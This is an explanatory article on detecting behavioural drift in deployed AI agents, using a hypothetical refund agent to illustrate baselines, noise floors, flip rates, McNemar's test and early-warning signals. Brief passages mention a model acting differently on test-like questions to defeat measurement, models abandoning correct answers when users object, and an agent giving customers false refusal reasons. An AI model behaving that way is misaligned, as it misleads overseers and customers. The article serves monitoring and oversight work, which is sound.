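# Signals that a system's behaviour is drifting, and how they are measured

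## What is behavioural drift, and what counts as a signal of it?

Behavioural drift is a change over time in what a system does, or how often it does it, in the same kind of situation. Operators of AI systems watch for it above all in agents, programs in which a language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) chooses actions and carries them out through other software. An agent's decisions can change even while it answers every request promptly and without a technical fault. For example, it might refuse a refund in June that it would have granted in March, without any error appearing in the logs.

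Engineers have monitored running software for decades, but monitoring AI systems for behavioural drift is new. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list setting baselines and detecting drift among the difficulties practitioners still face.

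### Behaviour as a set of probabilities

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different results on two runs. A description of the model's behaviour in a given kind of situation therefore has to include the probability of each action it might take.

A hypothetical agent handles refund requests for an online shop by approving them, refusing them or escalating them to a human employee. At launch it approves 60% of requests, refuses 30% and escalates 10%. If some months later it approves 70% of the same kinds of request, refuses 20% and escalates 10%, its behaviour has drifted. Drift can be sudden or gradual, and it can make the behaviour better or worse.

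Let qₜ(a | x) be the probability that the system takes action a in situation x at time t. Behavioural drift is a difference in q between two times, for at least one action in at least one kind of situation. How much drift an observer can find depends on the list of actions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring the probability that two consecutive versions of a system choose different broad types of outcome for the same request, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or authorizing an action. If 40 of 1,000 test requests change outcome after an update, the estimate is 4%. Some of those 40 may have changed by chance alone. The statistic also misses changes in the content of an answer whose type stays the same, as *RADE* acknowledges. For example, a refund agent would score zero if it refused exactly the same requests as before but now gave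 customers a false reason.

### Baseline and window

A baseline is the recorded behaviour that later behaviour is compared against, and a window is the period of time, or number of cases, covered by one reading. Say the shop uses the agent's first 1,000 decisions as its baseline: 600 approvals, 300 refusals and 100 escalations. It then takes a reading every week. If the agent approves 140 of 200 requests one week, the reading is 70%, ten points above the baseline of 60%. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses the term "reference window" for the baseline and "detection window" for the window being compared with it.

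The length of the window affects how quickly a change shows up and how much the reading varies by chance. If the agent goes overnight from approving 60% of requests to approving 70%, a one-week window shows roughly the full increase seven days later. A four-week window ending on the same day includes three weeks at the old rate and one at the new rate, so with equal traffic each week it shows about 62.5%. But a short window may contain few requests, and a rate measured from only 50 can easily differ from the true rate by seven points by chance.

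The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose an agent's approval rate rises by half a point a week, from 60% at launch to 70% after 20 weeks. An operator who compares each week only with the one before sees a half-point change each time and doesn't notice the drift. Comparing week 20 with the launch record shows the full 10-point rise.

A baseline can also become invalid when the underlying model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling the risks of agents, describes a monitor whose baseline consists of numerical representations of the agent's written reasoning. A new version of the model may shift those numbers so much that comparing them with the baseline is meaningless, so the framework requires the operator to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one before the agent returns to work. Counts of approvals and refusals, however, mean the same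 thing whichever model produced them. An operator who discarded them when the model changed would lose the best way to tell whether the agent's decisions had changed too.

### Data drift, concept drift and falling performance

Machine-learning research had a vocabulary for change before there were agents of this kind. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, starts from the joint probability of the cases that arrive, X, and the right answers to them, y, and splits it in two:

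Pₜ(X, y) = Pₜ(X) × Pₜ(y | X)

Data drift is a change in the first factor, meaning that different cases arrive. Concept drift is a change in the second, meaning that the right answer to the same case has changed. Usage varies. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, lists these names alongside "virtual drift" and "real drift", while the 2020 review applies "concept drift" to a change in either factor. Both factors describe the world the system works in rather than the system's own decisions, so behavioural drift, a change in q, must be defined separately.

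Data drift is the easiest change to mistake for behavioural drift. Suppose that half of the shop's refund requests are for damaged goods and half are for late returns, and that the agent treats the two very differently. The table gives the percentages of requests that the agent approves, refuses and escalates, in that order.

| Situation | Damaged goods | Late returns | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
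| Launch, half of each kind | 90 / 5 / 5 | 30 / 55 / 15 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Three quarters damaged goods, agent unchanged | 90 / 5 / 5 | 30 / 55 / 15 | 75 / 17.5 / 7.5 |
| Half of each kind, agent changed | 70 / 25 / 5 | 50 / 35 / 15 | 60 / 30 / 10 |

In the second row, a careless courier has filled the queue with broken parcels, so the overall approval rate rises by 15 points although the agent handles every kind of request exactly as before. In the third row, the agent has become stricter about damage and more lenient about lateness, but the overall figures do not change. The definition of behavioural drift refers to the same kind of situation because an overall rate depends on both how the system behaves and which requests it receives.

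Concept drift would occur if the shop extended its return period from 30 days to 45. The agent should then approve a request made on day 40, which it should previously have refused. The requests would be the same, and so would the agent's decisions if nobody updated its instructions. Its accuracy would usually fall, but it would rise if the agent had been wrongly approving such requests all along. Falling accuracy is the main concern in practice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites studies of clinical prediction models whose performance dropped significantly where nobody regularly recalibrated or revalidated them.

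Behavioural drift can also occur without changing any score. Suppose the shop's policy allows the agent either to approve or to escalate claims for cheap items, and the agent escalated them at launch but now approves them. The requests and the policy are unchanged, and the policy allows both decisions, so measures of correctness stay the same. However, staff see fewer cases and the shop pays out more quickly.

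A fall in performance is related to all of these. If each case has one right action, and the system's choice depends only on the case, its expected accuracy at time t is the sum, over all situations x and actions a, of

Pₜ(x) × qₜ(a | x) × Pₜ(y = a | x)

Expected accuracy depends only on the mix of cases, the system's behaviour and the right answers. If none of these changes, a measured fall in accuracy is due to chance or a fault in the measurement. Performance in a broader sense can still fall. For example, complaints could double because the shop's bank starts taking ten days to pay out refunds, even though the agent's decisions are as good as before.

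Accuracy is a poor substitute for examining behaviour, because changes in q can cancel out in the formula's sum. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They measured consistency, robustness and predictability separately from accuracy in 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model may reach a correct answer by sound reasoning, a memorized pattern or coincidence, and that a single score does not distinguish between these.

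The shop can also measure behavioural drift without knowing the right answers, using only the record of requests and decisions it already has. Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, which Rao and colleagues report are often late, costly or missing in live use. Detecting concept drift requires them too, because a change in the right answers alone doesn't show up in the incoming cases.

### Where the change can arise

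A product's behaviour can change even when its operator has not touched the code and the application has not visibly changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* gives several causes: providers release new model versions, product teams edit prompt templates, and the documents that the system looks up are revised.

A system's behaviour can drift because of a change in its model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's output. Many operators rent a model from a provider and reach it over the internet under a fixed name, and the provider can put a new version behind that name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through this kind of access twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long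 conversations had reversed. This shows that the service changed, but not that the weights were the cause, because the provider could also have altered the instructions or filters around the model. *Recursive Governance* points out that a provider's release is not an event in the customer's own change-control procedure, so that procedure would not ordinarily catch it.

The system also includes the shop's standing instructions to the agent and the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Adding one sentence about fraud to those instructions could turn many approvals into escalations.

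*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) attributes the variation between identical runs to random sampling and to the software and hardware that serve the model. It calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", although the variation can occur without any change to the system. If the software and hardware do contribute, moving the model to other machines may change some of its decisions, most likely those that were already close.

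The tools an agent uses can also change. Rabanser and colleagues test agents against edits that preserve meaning, such as reordered fields in the data a tool returns, new date formats and renamed parameters. If the order database that the refund agent reads switches from month-first to day-first dates, the agent may read a purchase date of 4 March as 3 April and treat a late return as on time.

The last possible source of drift is what the agent has accumulated, which includes the text of the current session and any memories it keeps between sessions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the effect of memories by placing them in the instructions of several models and observing their tool use. Biased memories degraded tool use in every model, while neutral memories had little effect, which suggests that the content caused the damage rather than the extra text. When separate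 memory software decided what to store and retrieve, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

If an agent behaves differently because it has new memories, whether it has drifted or is simply in a new situation depends on where one draws the line between system and situation. It makes sense to count the customer's request as the situation and everything else that shapes the response, including the agent's memories, as the system. The customer supplies only the request, and a refusal affects them the same way whether it comes from new weights or from something the agent stored last week.

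### The four signals

All of these changes can happen without affecting the measures that engineers usually watch. Error rate measures how often the software fails to complete a request, and latency measures how long an answer takes. If the refund agent began refusing everybody tomorrow, each refusal would still be a complete, well-formed answer that arrived in the same two seconds, and the error rate could stay at zero. Rao and colleagues therefore distinguish between monitoring whether the system still works as intended and monitoring whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service.

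Varun Raj makes the same case at length in *When Correct Systems Produce the Wrong Outcomes*, an essay published on April 28, 2026 on Radar, the blog of the technology publisher O'Reilly. Raj is a cloud and AI engineering executive with nearly two decades of experience, according to the author's note in *Dispatches from O'Reilly*. He argues from schematic examples and presents no data or experiments.

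Raj mainly argues that correct steps can add up to a wrong result. An agent retrieves relevant but incomplete information, draws a plausible conclusion from it, acts on that conclusion, and then uses the result as context for its next decision. A check at each step tests only whether that action is permissible, so it cannot reveal that refusals have doubled since the spring. This argument is persuasive, but Raj goes too far in adding that invalid steps do not cause behavioural drift. The misread purchase date is an invalid step, and it would cause a lot of drift.

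In place of errors, the O'Reilly essay proposes four patterns to look for:

- Changes in how similar situations are handled. The agent used to approve refunds for parcels that arrived crushed, and now it refuses most of them.
- Increasing variability in decision sequences. At launch the agent checked the order, then the policy, then decided. Now it does these in a different order each time, or skips one, and the same request put to it ten times gets six approvals and four refusals where it used to get ten approvals.
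- Divergence between expected and observed outcomes. The shop's written rule implies that about one request in ten should reach a human, and one in thirty does.
- Instability in response patterns. Approvals run at 60% one week, 75% the next and 50% the week after, with no change in the requests.

The essay doesn't explain the items in its list, and the refund examples are added here. The second and fourth items in particular overlap. Here the second means variability within a window and the fourth means swings from one window to the next, but there are other ways to separate them. The third item requires a stated expectation, while the others require only a record of what the system did before.

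Raj describes these signals as "not binary", meaning that they indicate that something is changing, not that something is broken. This does not quite fit the essay's own definition of behavioural drift as gradual divergence from an intended course, since a higher approval rate may be exactly what the shop intended when it rewrote the agent's instructions. The neutral definition, a change in the probabilities, fits the signals better. Raj is right that the signals are not binary, because an approval rate can be one, five or twenty points from its baseline, with no natural threshold for drift, whereas a request either produces an error or does not. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of requests. A rate of 70% against a baseline of 60% means little if it comes from 20 requests, but much more if it comes from 2,000.

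## How much does an unchanged system disagree with itself, and when is a change in that a signal?

An unchanged AI system can approve a refund on one run and refuse the same refund on the next. An operator who sees a decision change between March and June therefore needs to know how often that decision varies across runs of an unchanged system. The amount of variation can also drift, even while the usual decision stays the same.

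### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature setting, so a lower temperature favours high-scoring tokens more strongly. Suppose the refund agent's next word at a temperature of 1 is "approve" with probability 0.8 and "refuse" with probability 0.2. At 0.7 the probability of "approve" rises to about 0.88, and at 2 it falls to about 0.67. At zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same request ought to get the same answer.

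In practice it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

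Other people's traffic can make an unchanged language model answer the same request differently. A server handles requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) divides up and orders its sums. This can shift the scores of possible tokens slightly, which is enough to swap two that are almost level. Engineers commonly blame GPUs for finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines, an AI company, rejects this explanation for ordinary use of a language model because the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result each time.

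Engineers at one company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the GPU routines with ones whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The replacements were slower. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two versions. A customer who rents a model can't install these routines because the provider runs the servers.

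*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model's responses can also change significantly when the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changes. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because a rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the rest of the working.

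### The null test and the noise floor

A null test measures the background variation in an unchanged system. The operator takes two samples from that system and compares them exactly as they would compare samples from two different dates. The difference between the two samples is the noise floor.

In the previous section's example, 40 of 1,000 test requests changed outcome after an update. Suppose the operator runs the old version twice on those requests. If 35 outcomes differ between the two runs, the 40 changes are hardly evidence that the update altered the system's behaviour. If only five differ, chance is a poor explanation for the 40.

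The null test has to copy the conditions of the real comparison. Rounding depends on server load, so two samples taken in the same quiet minute may agree more closely than two taken on a Monday morning and a Saturday night. An operator who rents a model also can't be certain that the provider didn't change it during the test. Alternating requests between the two samples helps, because a change halfway through then affects both about equally.

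In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, Claire Nicholson measured the background variation in gpt-4o-mini, run through OpenAI's service, and llama3.1-8b, run on a local machine. She used five categories of prompt, including open-ended advice and translation under strict formatting rules. One dataset had 100 prompts with 30 runs each, and the other had 25 prompts with 20 runs each. She repeated each prompt exactly, reworded it slightly, or included the model's previous answer in the next prompt.

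In the table, the first figure in each pair is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. The second is the average Jaccard similarity between two answers, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

| Temperature and type of prompt | gpt-4o-mini | llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, exact repeat | 0.240 / 0.893 | 0.093 / 0.966 |
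| 0, reworded | 0.572 / 0.632 | 0.274 / 0.789 |
| 0, previous answer reused | 0.200 / 0.971 | 0.100 / 0.910 |
| 0.7, exact repeat | 0.987 / 0.518 | 0.987 / 0.471 |
| 0.7, reworded | 1.000 / 0.440 | 1.000 / 0.403 |
| 0.7, previous answer reused | 1.000 / 0.706 | 0.973 / 0.632 |

Only the exact repeats are strictly a null test. However, small differences in wording more than doubled the share of distinct answers at temperature zero, so an operator who compares March's requests with similar but not identical requests from June needs the higher noise floor from the reworded prompts.

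The share of distinct answers is a poor estimate of how often two runs disagree, though Nicholson treats it as roughly the chance that a second run gives a new answer. A prompt that gets the same answer in all 30 runs has a share of 1/30, or 0.033, rather than zero. A prompt that gets two answers equally often has a share of only 0.067, although two runs disagree about half the time. The gap is larger in the Feynman experiment, where 1,000 runs produced 80 distinct answers, a share of 0.08. The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would differ more than 92% of the time.

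The llama3.1-8b result is also hard to explain. Nicholson describes fixed random seeds, a single GPU and a batch size of one, which should produce identical answers according to Thinking Machines' account. Something else must have varied, but the paper does not identify it. The paper also calls the local model Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3 in another. The broad pattern of more variation at higher temperatures and for reworded prompts is more believable than the exact figures. However, all of the figures concern wording, and an agent could phrase a refusal in 30 different ways without changing its decision.

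### Measuring disagreement on a single case

Suppose the agent approves a particular case with probability p. Two independent runs disagree when one approves and the other refuses, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero when the agent always makes the same decision and peaks at 0.5 when p is 0.5.

Entropy measures how uncertain the decision is, in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

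With two possible actions, entropy runs from 0 bits when the system always chooses the same action to 1 bit when it chooses each half the time. With more than two, entropy is the sum of −pₐ log₂ pₐ over all actions a, where pₐ is the probability of action a, and the chance that two runs disagree is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

Operators often care whether an agent gets something right every time. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ.

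Suppose a customer's parcel arrived crushed and the agent should approve the refund, but its chance of doing so falls from 0.95 to 0.80.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Usual decision | Approve | Approve |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 0.095 | 0.32 |
| Entropy, in bits | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Chance of five approvals in five runs | 0.77 | 0.33 |

The agent now wrongly turns away one such customer in five instead of one in twenty, but a check that recorded only its usual decision would find no change.

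Five runs of one case would not reliably reveal this, because even before the change the agent fails to give five approvals 23% of the time. Suppose instead that the shop has 100 cases like this one and gives each to the agent twice. Before the change, about nine or ten pairs disagree, and chance typically moves that count by about three in either direction. After the change, about 32 disagree, far more than chance would explain. Cases in which the agent is nearly undecided are especially sensitive to small changes, so they are useful for detecting them.

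Neither disagreement nor entropy shows the direction of a change. If the chance of approval fell from 0.95 to 0.05, disagreement would be 0.095 before and after, even though the agent had reversed its policy. An operator has to compare the decisions as well as how much they vary.

Longer outputs need other measures. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, puts the same query to a model many times. Besides entropy and Jaccard similarity, it lists the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a count divided by its mean), the Gini coefficient (how much a few brands dominate the recommendations) and how similar the answers are in meaning. It treats change over time separately, with its own statistical tests.

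### Variation within a case and between cases

A shop does not usually put the same request to its agent twice, so its logs mix two kinds of variation. Customers bring different cases, and the agent may be undecided about any one of them. Let pᵢ be the chance of approval for case i, and P the average over all cases. The variance of a yes-or-no decision then splits exactly:

P(1 − P) = variance of pᵢ across cases + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

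If half the cases have a 90% chance of approval and the other half 30%, P is 0.6 and the total variance is 0.24. Differences between cases contribute 0.09, and the agent's inconsistency within cases contributes 0.15.

The total variance depends only on the approval rate, so it can't show how much of the variance lies between cases and how much within them. One agent might always approve the same 60% of cases and always refuse the rest, while another might approve every case at random with a 60% chance. Both have a total variance of 0.24, but it lies entirely between cases for the first agent and entirely within them for the second. An agent could drift from the first behaviour to the second without its weekly approval rate moving, even though chance would now decide which customers got refunds.

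The shop has to run at least some cases twice to separate the two parts. The within-case part is half the average disagreement between the two runs, and subtracting it from the total leaves the variation between cases.

### Swings from one window to the next

Variation within a window is also different from instability between windows. The coin-tossing agent is as inconsistent as an agent with a 60% approval rate can be, but its weekly rate will stay near 60% as long as the coin stays the same. An agent that applies one rule to every case within a week can still have unstable weekly rates if the rule changes from week to week.

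An unchanged system's approval rate will still vary from week to week by chance. With 200 requests a week and a true approval rate of 60%, the weekly rate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The O'Reilly essay describes unstable response patterns as a signal, with weekly rates of 60%, 75% and 50%. At 200 requests a week, the variance of those rates is about 13 times what chance would produce. With only 20 requests a week, the expected standard deviation would be about 11 points, and the same three rates would be unremarkable.

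The shop can lower this noise floor by giving the agent the same 200 test cases every week. The mix of cases then no longer varies, so only the within-case part of the variance contributes to the noise. In the example with approval chances of 90% and 30%, this reduces the standard deviation from 3.5 points to about 2.7. Using the same cases also rules out a change in the incoming requests as the explanation for a swing.

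### How consistent agents are from run to run

The most detailed recent measurements for agents come from Rabanser and colleagues. They ran each task five times, using 165 GAIA research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and a checked set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which do not offer that setting and ran at the providers' defaults.

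Their score for outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs have different outcomes, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. In an example they use, an agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Scores based on five runs are somewhat too high, because so few runs tend to understate the variation. An agent that succeeded on every task with probability 0.5 would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true score is 0.

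Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents often failed tasks they had already shown they could do. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem. If that is right, a team that upgrades to a more capable model may see more variation even as accuracy improves, and it needs a new null test before interpreting later readings.

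The researchers also compared the agents' sequences of actions. One measure uses how often each type of action occurs, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the refund agent checks the order and then the policy before deciding, and on the next run checks the policy first, the frequencies match perfectly but two of the three steps are in different positions. Agents scored much higher on the first measure than on the second, which means they chose similar actions from run to run but in varying order. Someone who monitors only the order of steps will therefore find a lot of variation in an agent that has not changed.

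These comparisons are between different models rather than of one model over time. They give a rough idea of how high the noise floor can be, but not of how often variability drifts in live use.

### When variability falls

A drop in variation can also be drift. If the refund agent starts refusing everyone, its disagreement and entropy both fall to zero. It would also get a perfect score for outcome consistency, because it would always succeed on the cases that deserve refusal and always fail on the rest. GPT-4 came close to this in June 2023, when it gave nearly the same answer to every question in one test.

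*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a case in which accuracy fell while the two monitored scores rose, as the replies became more alike and stayed locally coherent. The researchers replayed completed sessions as a stream and, from session 49, switched from sessions with a fresh opening to ones that carried the earlier dialogue. They compared the last window before the switch with the final window using Cliff's delta, the chance that a value from the later window is higher minus the chance that it is lower. For one score, the median delta was +0.46 in GPT-4o-mini and +0.42 in Llama-4 Scout.

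A monitor that sounded an alarm only when replies became less alike would have missed this failure. One that tracked changes in both directions could have registered a change, but a rise in similarity doesn't show whether the answers are getting better or worse. The researchers also set three tests of whether such a monitor could detect the decline early enough without false alarms, and no method passed any.

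The right amount of variation depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. For a refund agent, a fall in disagreement might mean that clearer instructions have settled the borderline cases, or that the agent has stopped reading the requests.

### Does rising variability warn of an abrupt shift?

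If an agent's decisions become more erratic, that could be a sign that something worse is coming. Ecology has a well-developed version of this idea, which Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reviewed across lakes, climate, medicine and finance in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). Some systems have a tipping point, beyond which they move abruptly to a different state. As they approach it, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is known as critical slowing down.

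Let yₙ be the system's distance from its normal state at reading n. A simple model is

yₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + σ·εₙ

where a is the fraction of a disturbance that survives until the next reading, εₙ is a new random disturbance and σ sets its size. The variance of y is then σ²/(1 − a²). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples although the disturbances themselves are no bigger, and as a approaches 1 the variance grows without limit. The correlation between successive readings, or autocorrelation, is equal to a, so it should rise as well.

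The effect has appeared in real systems. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signals were evident more than a year before the food web finished changing. Scheffer and colleagues show a recording of brain activity whose variance rose minutes before an epileptic seizure.

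But they also acknowledge limits to the method. A sudden, permanent change from outside gives no warning, because the system never gradually approached a threshold. An agent's behaviour changes this way when a provider replaces the model behind a service overnight. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) explains that a single large random fluctuation can also push a stable system into another state.

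False alarms are a problem too. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that slowing down and rising variance also precede a type of transition in which the stable state does not suddenly disappear. According to *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025), one-off shocks can raise variance on their own, and variance may fall near a tipping point if data are scarce or outside disturbances weaken. The paper recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation rise together.

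Whether a warning signal appears before a tipping point can depend on what the observer measures. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a model in which the autocorrelation of a system's position approaches 1 near the tipping point, while that of its velocity shows no slowing down. *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that for a broad class of its models the shift to uniform output is an abrupt transition that gives no such warning.

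The ecological argument applies to an AI system only if disturbances persist from one reading to the next. If an agent has no memory of earlier requests, one odd decision doesn't affect the next, so there is no recovery to slow down. The argument is more plausible for agents that keep memories or use their own output as context.

The other difficulty is that a yes-or-no decision with approval probability p has variance p(1 − p), so if p slides steadily from 0.95 to 0.05, the variance must rise until p reaches 0.5 and then fall. The rise comes before the usual decision changes, but it would occur without any tipping point, and it would start the same way if the slide stopped at 0.80, where approval is still the usual decision.

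Nobody appears to have shown that rising variance predicts an abrupt shift in a deployed AI system. The closest attempt is *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulates societies of language-model agents and measures the autocorrelation of population size. Autocorrelation was higher than in the baseline both in societies without the value of benevolence (0.993) and in those without a second value (0.989). However, a slow trend in the population could also produce autocorrelation this close to 1. The study also compares different societies rather than following one system towards a shift that an observer could have predicted.

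Other work on AI has found or predicted parts of the pattern. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) shows that the variance of disagreement rises before coordination breaks down, but only in a mathematical model. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found that at intermediate temperatures, the text a model generates takes longer to settle into a steady pattern. This is critical slowing down within a piece of text as the temperature setting changes, and nobody has used it to warn of drift.

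Abrupt change during training can also have a precursor. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) studies small networks that memorize their training examples and much later suddenly learn the general rule. In Xu's earlier experiments on arithmetic, the curvature of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) began to rise sharply 600 to 1,600 training steps before the networks generalized. Customers who rent a model can't measure this curvature because they lack access to the model's internals, and it doesn't measure how much decisions vary.

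A proper test of whether rising variability warns of an abrupt shift would need repeated runs of the same cases before many such shifts in live agents, and the same record for agents that never shifted. The second group is needed to show how often variability rises without a shift following.

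## How can one tell that similar situations are being handled differently?

To tell whether a system has started handling a situation differently, an observer has to compare its decisions on matched cases at different times. Matched cases are identical, or alike in every respect that should matter to the decision. An operator can obtain them by resubmitting stored cases, altering a case in ways that shouldn't change the decision, or searching live traffic for new cases that resemble old ones. The flip rate is the share of matched cases whose decision differs between two dates.

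### Replaying stored cases

Suppose the shop stores 200 refund requests and the agent's decisions on them at launch. It replays the requests the same day and 10 decisions differ, so the noise floor is a flip rate of 5%. Eight weeks later it replays the requests again, and 24 decisions differ from the launch decisions.

| | Approved in week 8 | Not approved in week 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at launch | 114 | 6 | 120 |
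| Not approved at launch | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Of the 200 requests, the agent now approves 18 that it had refused or escalated, and no longer approves six that it had approved. The approval rate has risen by (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points, but the flip rate is (18 + 6)/200, or 12%.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain. It leaves out the 176 cases whose decision stayed the same. If the agent has not changed and approves a given case with probability p on every run, the chance that it approves first and refuses later is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of the reverse. The 24 flips should therefore split like 24 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as lopsided as 18 to 6, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.02.

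*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses an approximate version of the test to compare models on the same 164 programming problems under different instructions. If b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

For the shop, this is 144/24 = 6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.014. The exact calculation is safer with so few flips.

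The pairing makes a large difference. If the shop compared 120 approvals out of 200 with 132 out of 200 as though the requests were unrelated, the probability would be about 0.21, and it would probably conclude that nothing had changed. That comparison allows for the chance that one sample had easier requests, which is impossible when both samples contain the same requests.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) provides a real example in its study of models that abandon an answer when the user objects. For one model, two kinds of objection changed the answer at overall rates less than a percentage point apart. But among the questions where only one kind changed the answer, one kind did so about three times for every ten times the other did. These figures imply that the two kinds gave different results on fewer than 2% of the questions, so the effect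 was lopsided but small.

McNemar's test does not detect flips that cancel out. If 12 of the shop's 24 flips had gone each way, the approval rate would still be 60% and the test would show no imbalance. Yet 24 decisions would have changed, compared with 10 when the agent was the same. The shop can test this difference by counting the cases that flipped in only one of the two replays. If the early 10 and the later 24 have no cases in common, the counts are 10 and 24, and the same exact test gives a probability of about 0.02. Any overlap makes the evidence stronger. The agent would have drifted, because some customers who would have got a refund at launch would now go without, and about as many others would gain one.

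The coin-toss argument works only if the shop chose the cases without regard to the agent's decisions at launch. If it stored only requests that the agent had approved, every flip would be away from approval. An unchanged agent with a 95% chance of approving each request would produce about 10 flips in 200, all in the same direction, and the test would wrongly show strong evidence of change.

Sorting decisions into "approved" and "not approved" also hides any move between refusal and escalation. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of retail cases in which the refund policy is ambiguous, found that in all four models, agents with a "direct" persona refused most often and agents with a "very helpful" persona refused least often. The models differed in whether full refunds, partial refunds or escalations replaced the refusals. An operator can detect such moves by recording each type of decision as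 a separate category and comparing the flips in both directions between each pair of categories.

### What a replay leaves out

Replaying a stored request can mislead if the agent sees the current date. If a customer asked for a refund nine days after buying a kettle, a replay eight weeks later will make it seem that they waited 65 days. The agent may refuse the request for that reason alone, so the shop has to replay it with the original date, order records and any other data the agent looks up. But such a replay won't reveal drift caused by the live tools, such as the misread purchase dates described earlier.

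The set also contains only the kinds of request that existed when the shop built it. If the shop starts selling furniture in May, requests stored in March won't show how the agent treats a scratched table.

A system might also recognize the replay as a test. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that a model that behaves differently on test-like questions can defeat any measurement of this kind. Kaplan found that drift was no smaller on his most test-like questions than on the others, but he could not rule the problem out. Stored requests from real customers should be harder to recognize than invented ones.

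### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known comparison of this kind, led to a dispute over which cases it should have included. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The later version of their paper covers mathematics, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that require several sources, programming, a medical exam and visual puzzles. For many of these tasks, they report both a score and a mismatch rate (or flip rate), which is the share of questions on which the March and June answers differ.

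On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5 lost only 0.8 points of accuracy, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The June versions corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, and the two mostly cancelled out in the score.

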